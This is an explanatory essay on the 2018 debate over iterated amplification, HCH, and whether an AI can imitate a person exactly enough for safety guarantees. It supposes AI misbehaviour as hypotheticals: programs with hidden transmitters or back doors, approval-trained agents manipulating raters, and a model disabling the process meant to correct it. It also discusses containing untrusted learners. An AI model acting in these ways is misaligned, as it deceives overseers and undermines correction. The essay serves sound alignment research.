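# The 2018 debate over whether AI could imitate humans faithfully enough for iterated amplification

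## Iterated amplification and the human imitator at its base

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that are too large or intricate for a person to demonstrate or judge. A person works on a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI agent. A new agent then learns to do alone what that team did together, and the person takes on harder questions with copies of the new agent. Paul Christiano developed the proposal in the 2010s. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast that interviewed him, he received a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then researched AI alignment at OpenAI. He uses "alignment" in a fairly modest sense, to mean that a system tries to help its operators and does not work against them. The proposal is also called iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, and in 2018 its critics often called it "capability amplification".

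Iterated amplification builds each agent from the previous one, so it has to start with an agent there is reason to trust. The natural candidate was a model that imitates a good human. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, argued that nobody could safely get such an imitator without first solving most of the alignment problem. He had co-written *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) with the economist Robin Hanson.

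### How the loop works

Machine learning needs a training signal, a way to score what the learner does. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. Neither can adequately score the design of a transit system, and the real results take years to appear. If developers train on a measurable substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, the system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

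Amplification assembles a signal for the big task out of signals for small ones. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives an example from computer security. A person, H, has to say how to defend a collection of servers and routers. The whole question is too much for H, but H can see what it consists of and writes down three smaller ones: which attacks threaten the servers, which threaten the routers, and how might the two sorts of attack interact? Copies of the current agent, A[n], answer these, and H puts the answers together into a reply to the original question. H and the copies at work together make up the amplified system, Amplify(H, A[n]). It is slow, since every reply uses up some of H's time and several runs of the model. So the developers collect a great many of its questions and replies and train a model to go from question to reply in one step,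 with no splitting. This is distillation, and its product is the next agent:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

In the next round, a single copy can handle "defend this collection of machines," and H can ask about the security of a whole company, for example. The simplest questions are ones H can answer unaided. OpenAI's example is whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way. A search that used its neural network many times found better moves than the network's first choice, and the network then learned to produce those moves directly. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and Christiano and colleagues stress that iterated amplification has no such outside check. What counts as a good answer is implicit in how H splits questions and combines the replies, so the method depends heavily on H and on whatever stands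 in for H.

"Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts" tested iterated amplification on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The agent learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It also needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem into smaller ones, while ordinary training took tens of millions of examples of correct answers. But a hand-coded algorithm took the place of the human, and a second model learned to predict the algorithm's decisions so that the algorithm could be consulted less often. The results are therefore evidence that iterated amplification can run stably, but they provide no evidence about how well a model can imitate a person.

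The agent in those experiments began by answering at random. The amplified system was then just H with helpers that were no use yet, and the agent first learned to copy the easy answers H could give alone. The version debated in 2018 starts at the end of that stage, with a first agent, A[0], that already does roughly what a person would do.

Suppose that every copy is perfect and that H always asks three subquestions. A[0] then stands in for one person, A[1] for four (H and three helpers), A[2] for thirteen and A[10] for 88,573. If the rounds never end, the result is an infinitely deep tree of people. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". It is a human who answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that same human would if equipped with the machine. According to Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*,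 a chain of imitators would need unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time to reach HCH. HCH therefore serves as an ideal for reasoning about what the loop tends towards.

Many readers misunderstood even the ideal, HCH. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) distinguishes a weak HCH, whose members only pass questions down and answers up, from a strong one, whose members can also write to each other and to a shared memory. Zhu reports that by mid-2018 Christiano meant the strong version, while most of his readers had the weak one in mind. Zhu also tells readers to picture a trustworthy AI assistant at each node of the tree, rather than the human many of them had been picturing.

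### The induction

The reason for trusting A[10], or A[100], has the form of a proof by induction:

1. A[0] is aligned.
2. If A[n] is aligned, then Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned.
3. If Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned, then A[n+1] is aligned.

Grant all three and every agent in the series is aligned, however capable it becomes. At no point does anyone have to make a superhuman system trustworthy from a standing start, because a slightly weaker trustworthy system is always at hand to help. (A further assumption, that people with enough such help can eventually solve any problem worth solving, bears on how useful the agents are. It has no part in the argument for their safety.)

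Premise 2 is questionable because well-meaning agents can together produce a bad result. Zhu imagines an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes raising the number of views, and another group, which doesn't know what the views are for, raises the number by counting each view three times. Yudkowsky made the same point with a bureaucracy of good people who each handle a fragment of a computation that none of them understands, so their good intentions don't control what the computation does. Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but made the narrower claim that trouble comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and that one can try to combine agents in ways that add ability without adding those kinds.

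Stuart Armstrong (2018), in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, went further and denied that alignment is a property one agent in the series could pass to the next. A spam filter, for example, is aligned with its users as long as it has no power over who sends or receives messages. Write T[n] for the tasks that A[n] attempts and P[n] for the policies it can choose among. Armstrong was willing to believe that some process could make A[n+1] safe on T[n] using P[n]. But the purpose of the loop is to give A[n+1] new tasks, T[n+1], and new policies, P[n+1], and A[n]'s good behavior does not establish whether A[n+1] would be safe with those.

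This objection to the three lines above seems right. Christiano's side responded by changing the property that the induction preserves. On Zhu's account, the property is closer to corrigibility, meaning that an agent tries to keep its overseer informed and in charge, accepts correction, and asks when it is unsure what the overseer would approve of. This disposition might well hold up better on unfamiliar tasks than a fixed list of values. Zhu lists whether it can be defined precisely among the agenda's open problems.

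Premise 3 has to hold very nearly without exception. If each round carried an independent 1 per cent chance of losing the property, the chance of losing it within a hundred rounds would be about 63 per cent. Premise 3 matters only if premise 1 is true, since otherwise there is no property to preserve.

### Copying a person and pleasing one

Imitation can enter the scheme at two points. Developers can train the first agent, A[0], to imitate a person, and they can train each later agent to imitate an amplified system, which is a person working with copies of the previous agent. No single human has ever behaved as an amplified system does, and the system changes each round. Premise 1 depends on how well A[0] imitates the person, and premise 3 depends on how well the later agents imitate the amplified systems.

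Yudkowsky used "D-imitation" for an imitation with some tolerated degree of imperfection, D, and "DD-imitation" for an imperfect imitation of a system whose parts are themselves D-imitations. The D is a quantity of error and, unlike the D in IDA, does not stand for distillation.

Imitation is also only one way to train an agent on human judgement. In an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory writing, Christiano compared it with approval, where the agent takes whichever action its user would rate most highly. Suppose a chess player trains one model of each kind. In a given position, the imitator castles about as often as she would. The approval-trained model considers every legal move, estimates how she would rate each, and plays the one with the highest estimate. It can find a strong move that she would never have thought of, but it can also find a bad move that she would mistakenly rate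 highly. If her ratings contain such a mistake, searching for the highest rating is likely to find it.

Christiano thought both methods were forgiving. He wrote that a model needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would neither kill the user nor approve of it. Ryan Carey replied in the comments that this seemed true of actions within the range of things humans do. But he added that a system that optimises can leave that range, and is then likely to find high-scoring actions that nobody foresaw.

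Iterated amplification can train a model through either imitation or approval. Hubinger treats imitative amplification, in which a model is repeatedly trained to imitate its own amplified version, and approval-based amplification as separate proposals. Christiano and colleagues simply trained the agent to predict the amplified system's answers in their experiments, but they expected that many important applications would instead learn a reward from that system and train the agent to maximise it. Approval can also be used without iterated amplification. A later essay, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, treats approval-directed agents and the IDA algorithms as separate foundations of Christiano's programme.

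### Why an exact copy would be safe

What made imitation attractive takes a few lines to state. Let p_H(y | x) be the probability that a certain person produces output y in situation x, and p_A(y | x) the probability that the model does. The model is an exact imitation if

p_A(y | x) = p_H(y | x) for every x and y.

Let B be any set of outputs, such as all computer programs with a hidden back door. The probability that the model's output falls in B is the sum of p_A over the members of B, which equals the same sum for the person. If the person never writes back doors, the model never does either. This holds even if nobody has defined B, can recognise its members, or has thought of it.

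The approval-trained agent offers nothing comparable. It picks the action a that maximises the expected rating, which guarantees only that no other action had a higher expected rating. A program with a back door that the rater cannot see may score as well as a clean program. Yudkowsky discusses this gap as the "X-and-only-X" problem.

An imitator that satisfies the equation copies a person's vices as faithfully as their virtues, so it matters whom one copies. Yudkowsky was willing to grant that Christiano himself and the researcher Carl Shulman were reasonably aligned. The equation also has to hold for every x, including situations in which no one has ever observed the person, such as a working day as one anonymous member of a team of 88,573.

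Yudkowsky described the appeal of imitating humans two years before he attacked the proposal built on it. His *Imitation-based agent* (2016) defined an AI whose central loop is to output the closest match it can find to what a reference human would do. He noted that this behaviour is easier to specify for supervised learning than a goal is, and that it might avoid many undesirable things that goal-seeking agents do and the human clearly would not. He credited Christiano with inventing the idea and called it the base case of larger proposals in which AIs recursively imitate systems of humans and AIs.

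### The exchange of 2018

The critics of 2018 mostly worked from a summary by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a funder that Christiano has advised. habryka (2018) linked to it on 5 March in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*, a post on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of the argument took place. Cotra uses imitation learning as the example of how to train A[0] and doesn't mention corrigibility, an omission that a commenter under Armstrong's post complained about. This may be why participants sometimes misunderstood each other later.

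Meanwhile, Christiano (2018) offered $10,000 in *Prize for probable problems* for the best evidence that his approach was "doomed", with a deadline of 20 April. Half of the money went to Wei Dai, for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces. The rest went to an argument about the amplified system's vulnerability to malicious inputs and to a post that set out a design constraint. None of the winning entries depended on how accurately a model can imitate a person.

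Yudkowsky wrote his critique on 16 March, and MIRI (2018) published it almost unedited on its blog on 19 May, with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal he was attacking, and Christiano denied that he was counting on exact imitation. Zhu's FAQ followed on 1 July. Christiano had asked for corrections to serious errors in earlier drafts, then endorsed the result as a reasonable account of his views. The FAQ calls the idea that the agenda consists of imitation at every stage "a common misconception".

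## The argument that exact imitation is harder than superhuman ability

Yudkowsky's doubts about imitation go back at least to 2016, when he described the imitation-based agent. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed human imitation as one of eight problems for researchers to work on. They considered it a good goal because, if an AI correctly does what a trusted person would have done after some thought, the outcome should be no worse than if that person had had the AI's abilities. In their set-up, developers have a large set of questions answered by one person, and they train a system to answer new questions as that person would. A distinguisher, a second model that learns to tell the system's answers from the person's, might help with the training.

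They were unsure whether this could work for difficult tasks, such as imitating an engineer designing a new type of jet engine or a topologist answering mathematical questions. A system might need a detailed psychological model of such people to imitate them, and that might be significantly harder than training a system to do the engineering directly. Developers can score an engine on thrust and fuel consumption and accept any design that scores well. An imitator has to produce the engine this particular engineer would design, with the alloy she favours out of habit and without the improvement she would miss.

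In an earlier essay, *Against mimicry*, Christiano considered the complaint that predicting a person is a roundabout way of solving the person's problems. He answered that ordinary AI techniques can help with the prediction. For instance, a planning algorithm helps to predict which plan someone will follow. This makes imitation less wasteful, but it also means that a good imitator of a planner may well contain a planning algorithm.

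### From Shusaku to the whole brain

Taylor and colleagues left the matter open and asked for more research. But in his March 2018 critique, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky called it obvious that exact imitation is more demanding than superior capability, though he added that he had been surprised before when other people didn't find this sort of point obvious.

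His first example was Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. He argued that it is harder to build a program whose play a scholar could not distinguish from Shusaku's than to build one that beats him. Suppose that on each of 100 turns, four moves would preserve a winning position, and Shusaku would always choose one particular move of the four. Then there are 4^100 winning sequences of choices, and only one is his. A strong program that picks among the good moves at random would match all 100 of his choices with a probability of about 6 × 10^−61. A convincing imitator would also have to reproduce his weak moves.

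The second example was a pocket calculator. A person is much smarter than a calculator but cannot pass for one without pencil and paper. Yudkowsky wrote that to imitate the calculator, you need all of its abilities in addition to your own.

He applied the same reasoning to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. A machine that passed a strong version would probably have to be smarter than any human on Earth, since it would have all the human abilities as well as its own. He limited this to abilities that a person can show during the test, which would last a day in the version of amplification he had heard.

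The safety argument needs an exact copy of a person, so even passing the Turing test, which only requires fooling a judge, is not enough. Yudkowsky argued that a learner able to produce such a copy must have systems equivalent to entire human brains in its hypothesis space, the set of models it could learn. If no model in that set behaves as the person does, more data will not help. He did not see how a learner this powerful could be less than a superintelligence.

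He doubted that imitating a less able person would help much. The imitators might only have to match people with an IQ of 90 who think for one day, but they would also have to remain generally intelligent and well-meaning when developers assembled them into a strange bureaucracy. The AI behind them would still have to be powerful enough to think about whole systems of roughly that kind. He expected such an AI to be capable of powerful engineering and of slipping things past its developers. In later rounds, it would also have to imitate amplified systems, which are more capable than any of their members.

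Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. An exact imitator of a person has every ability that the person's behaviour can show.
2. To produce one, a learner must be able to find a model equivalent to a whole human brain.
3. A learner that can do this is a superintelligence.
4. AI becomes dangerous before it reaches that level.

If all four hold, dangerous AI arrives before the exact imitator does, and the learner that produces the imitator is itself dangerous.

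### What follows from logic alone

The logical part of the argument, which needs no experiment, came from a reader who signed as Eli, who wrote that there are many ways to be as skilled as somebody but few, and perhaps only one, to be indistinguishable from them. Any model that plays Go exactly as Shusaku does also plays at least as well as he does, but most models that play at least as well do not play exactly as he does. Anyone who has found an exact imitator has therefore found a player of his strength, but the reverse is not true.

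But it establishes rather little. The members of I are exactly as good as Shusaku and would win about half their games against him, so none is superhuman at Go. If producing such a model takes superhuman ability, that ability must be in the learner, or in some part of the model that isn't visible in its play.

A task is also not necessarily hard just because few outputs count as success. A photocopier cannot draw, yet it reproduces a drawing more exactly than any draughtsman could. But it copies only existing drawings, whereas an imitator must produce drawings the artist has not yet made. The difficulty of imitation therefore lies in new cases and depends on how much the imitator can learn about them from old ones.

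The calculator example also proves less than it seems to, because its imitator is a person, who already has other abilities. A second pocket calculator imitates the first one perfectly and has no further abilities. In the same way, an exact copy of a human brain, if somebody could make one, would be exactly as able as that human. The words "in addition to your own" therefore add the empirical premise that machine learning will reach human behaviour through a system that works differently and has large abilities of its own.

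That premise could well be true of any imitator people build, but it needs support. A trained model might imitate the engineer by reproducing the way she thinks, which would reproduce her skill too. Or it might solve engineering problems by its own methods and then work out which solution she would have reached. Only the second kind of model has to be a better engineer than she is. Yudkowsky allowed for an exception of the first kind, an AI that could simulate humans doing great feats of engineering without being capable of such feats itself, but he plainly didn't expect it.

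### Exact imitation and exact prediction

Yudkowsky returned to the argument in 2023 with better examples in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. GPTs are language models that learn by predicting the next word or word fragment in human text. He pointed out that the intelligence useful for predicting a text is not limited to the intelligence of its writer. An actress who knows you well enough can play you with all your mistakes without being prone to them herself.

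One of his examples uses a hash function, which turns a text into a short code. Anyone can compute the code from the text, but recovering the text from the code is practically impossible. In the example, a web page lists codes, each followed by its text. The person who wrote the page chose the texts first and then computed the codes. A model that predicts the page from left to right has to predict each text from its code, so it would have to break the hash function, which the person never did.

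A program that only has to write such pages has an easier task. It can choose a text, compute the code and print the code before the text. If it chooses texts with the same probabilities as the author, its pages have exactly the same distribution as the author's, and it needs no skill that the author lacks. Yudkowsky also noted that typical pages are far easier to generate than particular ones are to predict. This matters to the 2018 argument because predicting a person's output exactly, word by word, can require much more ability than the person has, while exactly imitating whole outputs does not in general require more.

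His other example is more favourable to the 2018 argument. Someone makes up a string of nonsense words, and a very powerful mind, which has perhaps also read that person's entire social media history, gives a 20 per cent probability that the next one will be "mongo". Saying "mongo" takes no intelligence, but if the speaker really would say it one time in five, an exact imitator must do the same, and someone or something has to infer that frequency from the evidence. A simple count would be enough if there were unlimited recordings of the speaker in that very situation, but inferring the frequency from the ordinary traces a person leaves is very hard. The superhuman premise is therefore most plausible as a claim about learning to imitate a particular person from limited data.

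Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also objected that a task's difficulty depends on how well it must be done. Predicting the signals from one's own retina well enough to function as a typical human is easier than predicting internet text almost perfectly, but no human predicts those signals perfectly either. The best possible score on a task is a poor guide to the score a particular system will reach. Yudkowsky endorsed a reading consistent with this objection, that prediction keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. Training may then push a model past human ability without bringing it close to exact imitation. Research on language models offers some support for this. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that even a small model predicts better than people do but writes less coherently. *To model human linguistic prediction,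 make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) finds that the growing accuracy of such models limits their use as models of human prediction.

Step 1 no longer holds once developers give up exactness. An imitator that may differ from the person may also lack some of the person's abilities, so a weaker learner might be able to produce it. But the guarantee about hidden properties depended on exactness too. Eli summarised the dilemma by saying that developers would need a superintelligence before they could build very exact imitators, while less exact ones would either not be very intelligent or come with no guarantee of safety.

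### The delay

Yudkowsky warned that people might not be able to build an exact imitator until dangerously long after they could build a dangerous AI. One of his conditions for taking a practical interest in the proposal was that AIs able to learn good enough imitations should arrive before other, unaligned AIs had ended the world.

The delay does not depend on step 3. Suppose the learner is not a superintelligence, and gradual improvements in training methods eventually make an exact imitator of the engineer possible. Other developers could have applied the same methods directly to designing engines. If Taylor and colleagues were right about the relative difficulty, they would have succeeded sooner, without waiting for a psychological model.

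However, neither a superhuman Go program nor a good designer of jet engines is a threat to the world. For the delay to be dangerous, superhuman ability would also have to come before exact imitation in areas such as general engineering or long-range strategy, and the Shusaku example cannot show that it would. The argument also does not establish how long the delay would be. A careful developer might be able to make up a delay of a few months, but almost certainly not one of ten years. Yudkowsky said only that the difficulty "could imply" a dangerous delay, which seems about as much as the argument supports.

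### The circle

His other conclusion was more damaging. If only a superintelligence can learn to be the first agent, developers must have a superintelligence before the first round begins, so iterated amplification cannot have made that superintelligence safe. In his notes on the critique, Eli called this passing the buck.

Limiting the learner's task to imitation does not help. Taylor and colleagues had already noted that an AI whose goal is to do what a trusted person would have done might operate on that person's brain to find out more precisely what that was.

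Yudkowsky considered three ways around this problem. Developers might first align the learner so that it tries to imitate faithfully, but then they would already have a method for making very powerful AIs follow instructions and could use it directly. He also expected further delay, because they would presumably have to keep the learner from improving itself without restraint. Alternatively, they might leave the learner untrusted and isolate it from the world. The containment would have to be extremely strict, and he would not let the learner ask its own questions about how people behave, so it could learn only from examples that others chose. A third possibility was to have many untrusted learners check one another, which raises questions of cost. He concluded from these objections together that nobody could get an aligned powerful AI this way without already having an aligned superintelligence.

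Whether the problem is circular depends on what kind of system the learner is. A commenter on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* complained that "superintelligence" suggests something with aims of its own. Existing learning systems search for hypotheses that fit the data. Some predict stock prices better than people do, and they show no sign of trying to escape. The commenter saw no reason why such a system would behave differently if it were a superhuman neuroscientist.

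Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, is a search of this sort. It adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error on the data, and it has no plans that anyone would need to distrust. Yudkowsky accepted that this method is neutral. In the comments on Zhu's FAQ, he also accepted that with enough computing power it could produce human-level thinking, as natural selection did. This concession undermines step 3, at least if "learner" means the search procedure, because natural selection is not itself a superintelligence.

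He worried about what the search would produce. He gave his most pointed version of the circularity problem in the same comments. He argued that if gradient descent is to produce an agent that defers to people and is better than gradient descent at building other such agents, that agent would have to be very smart, since a person with an IQ of 100 will not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even in a thousand years. The first step would therefore already yield something smart and dangerous, and gradient descent "is not smart enough to align that base case". He again cited natural selection, which selected for the spread of genes and produced creatures who want many other things.

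Yudkowsky addressed this argument to an imagined Christiano and expected the real one to say that he had a different idea in mind, which is more or less what happened. Christiano expected AI to take over optimisation in the very long run, but in practice he was nearly always talking about cases where gradient descent does the training. On that plan gradient descent produces A[1], so A[0] need not be clever enough to design its successor, and the comparison of IQs loses most of its force. The point about natural selection still applies, because it concerns what a neutral search for human-level behaviour may find. Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky thought that gradient descent was neutral only because it was weak, or that it was neutral but the sophisticated models it found would not be. One of these must be true for the circle to hold.

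### Christiano's agreement

Christiano wrote beneath the passage on Shusaku, the calculator and the Turing test that he totally agreed with the main claim. He said this was why his plan could not rely on perfect imitation to keep out hidden bad properties.

*Against mimicry* had already reached the same conclusion with a different argument. Christiano argued that even a machine that surpasses people in many respects may be unable to match them in others, so most realistic systems will fail to mimic a human exactly in any rich domain. He then asked what a machine should do instead, and found that "as close as possible" can be a poor answer.

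Suppose a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot fails in a fraction f of trials, it does the same thing as the person with probability 0.05f, because they match only when both fail. This probability is highest when f = 1, so the robot that imitates best by this measure always knocks the blocks over. Christiano observed that the same problem arises under other natural measures, including how hard it is to tell the two apart. The person actually wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, even though the person never stacks them that way.

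He concluded that developers get no guarantee that an imitator will do only what its user would do, and that, given an example like this one, they should not even want that guarantee. The agent's safety would have to come from something else. In 2018 he named informed oversight and reliability as two things it depended on. Informed oversight means giving an overseer enough insight into an agent's reasoning to notice a hidden bad purpose. Reliability means making sure that the agent does not fail badly on unusual inputs. He wrote that if Yudkowsky could convince him that either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

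## Why an inexact copy might not be safe

The only argument that covered dangers nobody had thought of depended on exact imitation. Yudkowsky wrote that it was not obvious to him how fast alignment degrades as an imitation becomes less exact, and he thought the answer depended on the kind of imperfection. He pressed the point because Christiano avoided the difficulty of perfect imitation by accepting an imperfect one.

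### Training for X and only X

Suppose developers train an AI to write programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They score each program by running it on thousands of scrambled cubes, checking that it solves them, and counting the moves. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI writes a program that solves the cubes but also drives the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. The program still passes every test, because the tests only measure how well it solves cubes.

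The developers could easily add a test for phone signals. But Y stands for any hidden side effect, and they want a program that the AI optimised only for solving cubes. Nobody knows how to write a score for that. Yudkowsky called this the X-and-only-X problem. He thought it would put careful developers at a disadvantage, because they would have to solve new basic problems before training, while a careless team could plug in the test for X and start. He found it extremely plausible that difficulties of this class would together add two years to development.

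Christiano described the problem slightly differently. He wrote that training by reward optimises the agent only for X but is liable to produce an agent that itself optimises for Y, and the agent's actions then serve both. In this account, the problem starts inside the agent, so an overseer who can examine the agent's reasoning has some chance of finding it, and Christiano's two-part answer relied on such an examination.

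A commenter under Yudkowsky's critique thought that a better score might be enough. If a model accurately predicted how much people value any event, it would give hidden phone signals a low score, and an AI trained on that score would avoid them. The commenter admitted that such a model would be very hard to build, but saw it as a matter of improving predictive accuracy, which researchers already work on. This seems too hopeful, because the model would have to detect the signals, which the developers failed to do, and an AI searching for high scores would tend to find actions that the model scored too highly.

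An exact imitator of an honest programmer avoids the problem altogether, because she would never hide a transmitter in a cube solver.

### What different kinds of inexactness preserve

Yudkowsky expected this guarantee to vanish very quickly if the copy's output is merely close to the original's, as measured by Euclidean distance, for instance. In the programming language C, for example, a double equals sign tests whether two values are equal, while a single one sets one value equal to the other. Deleting one character from a 10,000-character program can therefore turn a check on whether a user is the administrator into a command that makes the user the administrator, even though the two programs are 99.99 per cent identical. A random error would hardly ever delete that character, but Yudkowsky was thinking of perturbations that something intelligent chooses for their effect.

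Yudkowsky was much less worried about an agent that behaves exactly like Christiano but is five IQ points duller. If developers knew for sure that this was the copy's only flaw, he wrote, they would have a pretty good guarantee against cube solvers with hidden transmitters. The copy would be less competent but have the same motives. But building it would still require exact imitation of a particular person, even though that slightly duller Christiano doesn't exist. No known training method limits its errors to this harmless kind. Yudkowsky also worried that developers would have to lower the standard a long way before imitation stopped being an enormous task. By then, the thing they were imitating might not be very intelligent, or human, or known to be aligned.

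The Turing test sets a third standard, that a human judge cannot tell the copy from the person. Yudkowsky thought the guarantee was completely gone under this standard. A judge who cannot detect a hidden transmitter will pass a copy that adds one, or any other Y that people cannot detect. He compared this to having a person inspect the outputs of an untrusted superintelligence for obviously bad consequences, which he thought would fail for the same reason.

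The commenter who had proposed the better score objected that this conflates a malign plan disguised as a benign one with any imperfection too small to notice. If Christiano is not the sort of person who disguises malign plans, a copy that does so differs from him greatly, and a high-fidelity copy would by assumption have no such large error. The objection is reasonable for copies that resemble the person internally, but the Turing test compares only outputs. A large difference in motive can produce a small difference in output, or none until there is an occasion to act on it. Whether training on outputs also tends to reproduce motives is an empirical question, and in 2018 neither side had experiments to settle it.

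### Many calls

Part of the guarantee survives if closeness is measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference, over all sets of outputs, between the probability that the person's output falls in the set and the probability that the imitator's does. If the distance is d and the person never writes back doors, the imitator writes one with probability at most d, and again nobody has to define a back door. One can think of the imitator as doing what the person would have done, except with probability d, when it does something else.

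Iterated amplification calls on its agents a great many times, so d has to be very small. If each call departs from the person with a probability of at most d, whatever happened on the other calls, then

P(at least one departure in N calls) ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^N.

With d = 10^−6, the limit is about 8.5 per cent for the team of 88,573 that A[10] stands for, at one call each, and about 63 per cent for a million calls. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent for a million calls requires a d of about 10^−8. The same 1 per cent limit would require a d of about 10^−17 for the bureaucracy Yudkowsky imagined, which exchanges a quadrillion messages.

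These are limits on the chance of any departure, and most departures do no harm. For example, the imitator might write "begin" where the person would have written "start". But d doesn't measure which departures occur. Suppose that one imitator misspells a word in one call out of a million and another inserts a back door equally often. Both have d = 10^−6, but over a million calls the second will probably insert at least one back door.

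An imitator can also have a low average error and still be unreliable on some kinds of question. Suppose it is perfect except on one kind, which makes up a millionth of the training data and which it always gets wrong. Its average error is only 10^−6. But if the amplified system starts to produce such questions often, or an attacker finds out about them, the average measured in training no longer reflects the actual error rate. The formula above requires d to hold for every input, and testing on a sample of inputs can only estimate the average.

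### Errors that lead to more errors

An average taken over the person's own behaviour is also unreliable because an imitator's actions affect the situations it meets next. For example, a program might learn to steer in a driving game from recordings of a good player. The recordings show the middle of the road, because the player stays there. Once the program drifts towards the edge, it is somewhere the recordings never covered and is likely to make another mistake.

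Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's errors can compound with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a program disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of steps, measured in situations the expert encounters, and the loss at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the program's total expected loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the difference can be as much as 10.

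Even a small ε can lead to a large expected cost. A program can average ε = 0.001 over 100 steps by erring with probability 0.1 at the first step and never afterwards. If that one mistake puts it in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task, the total cost is 100, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If mistakes had no consequences for later steps, the same ε would give an expected cost of only Tε = 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

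The remedy is to let the program make its mistakes and have the expert correct them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a procedure for this called DAgger. The program plays, the expert marks what it should have done in each situation it reached, and the program trains again on all the data so far. After enough repetitions the extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the program itself gets into, and u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can put things right within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows roughly linearly with T.

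When a mistake cannot be reversed, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before. A car that has left the road can often return to it, but if an agent has installed a back door and someone has used it, good behaviour on later steps does not undo the harm. The correction procedure therefore helps most with ordinary incompetence and least with the departures Yudkowsky was worried about.

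Later work suggests the quadratic result is less general than it seemed. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed copying with the logarithmic loss, which scores a model by the probability it gave to the expert's actions. If the expert behaves deterministically and the model uses the same parameters at every step, the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly with the length of the task, even if the expert never corrects the model. The number can still grow quadratically for experts who act partly at random, as people seem to, unless mistakes are recoverable.

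Those results also assume that the expert is among the models the learner can represent, which Yudkowsky had named as a requirement for exact imitation. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied cases where this assumption fails in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. Language models learn to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the cases the researchers constructed, the learner can represent a model close to the expert, but this kind of training picks one whose error, on their measure, is larger by a factor that grows with the length of the text. Other methods could avoid this growth in principle, but the researchers proved that for one simple class of models, no efficient algorithm can avoid it entirely, given a standard cryptographic assumption. The problem may be worse for robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when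 Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions vary continuously, as the angle of a joint does.

So an imitator with a low error rate in training may do much worse over a long task. Whether it does depends on properties of the learner and the task that the error rate doesn't measure.

### Squiggles

In comments on Zhu's FAQ, Yudkowsky added an objection that more training data would not obviously answer. He expected gradient descent to produce functions with "weird squiggles", meaning odd behaviour on special inputs that look ordinary. He had in mind adversarial examples, in which an attacker changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. An image classifier that correctly identified the original then confidently misidentifies the altered copy, which was not in its training data.

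He thought Christiano tended to reason "We train for X and get X", when training actually produces something that mostly conforms to X but has squiggles. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He also did not think developers could rely on the system never meeting the special inputs. A powerful AI searches through possible plans and outputs, and any output that achieves a difficult goal is strange compared with a random one. The search could therefore lead the system into its own squiggles even without an outside attacker.

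Christiano replied that he didn't really know what Yudkowsky meant by squiggles. A model can perform badly on data unlike its training data, he argued, but developers can retrain it on the new data and repeat until its performance stabilizes. If the system generates weird inputs, developers train it on those inputs. This is the reasoning behind DAgger, applied to the whole system. Christiano thought the evidence so far was consistent with neural networks having what learning theorists call a regret bound, which means that over a long sequence of cases, in any order, the model does not do much worse in total than the best model it could have learned.

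He agreed that this does not cover everything. A bound on total errors still allows a few, and one may be too many if the model disables the process meant to correct it, which would end retraining. But he regarded this as a different problem from squiggles, because developers would no longer need to match a complicated target exactly. They would need only a model that never does one particular kind of thing, and he hoped that many models would qualify.

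He guessed that classifying every adversarially altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He thought that training on altered images would probably work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

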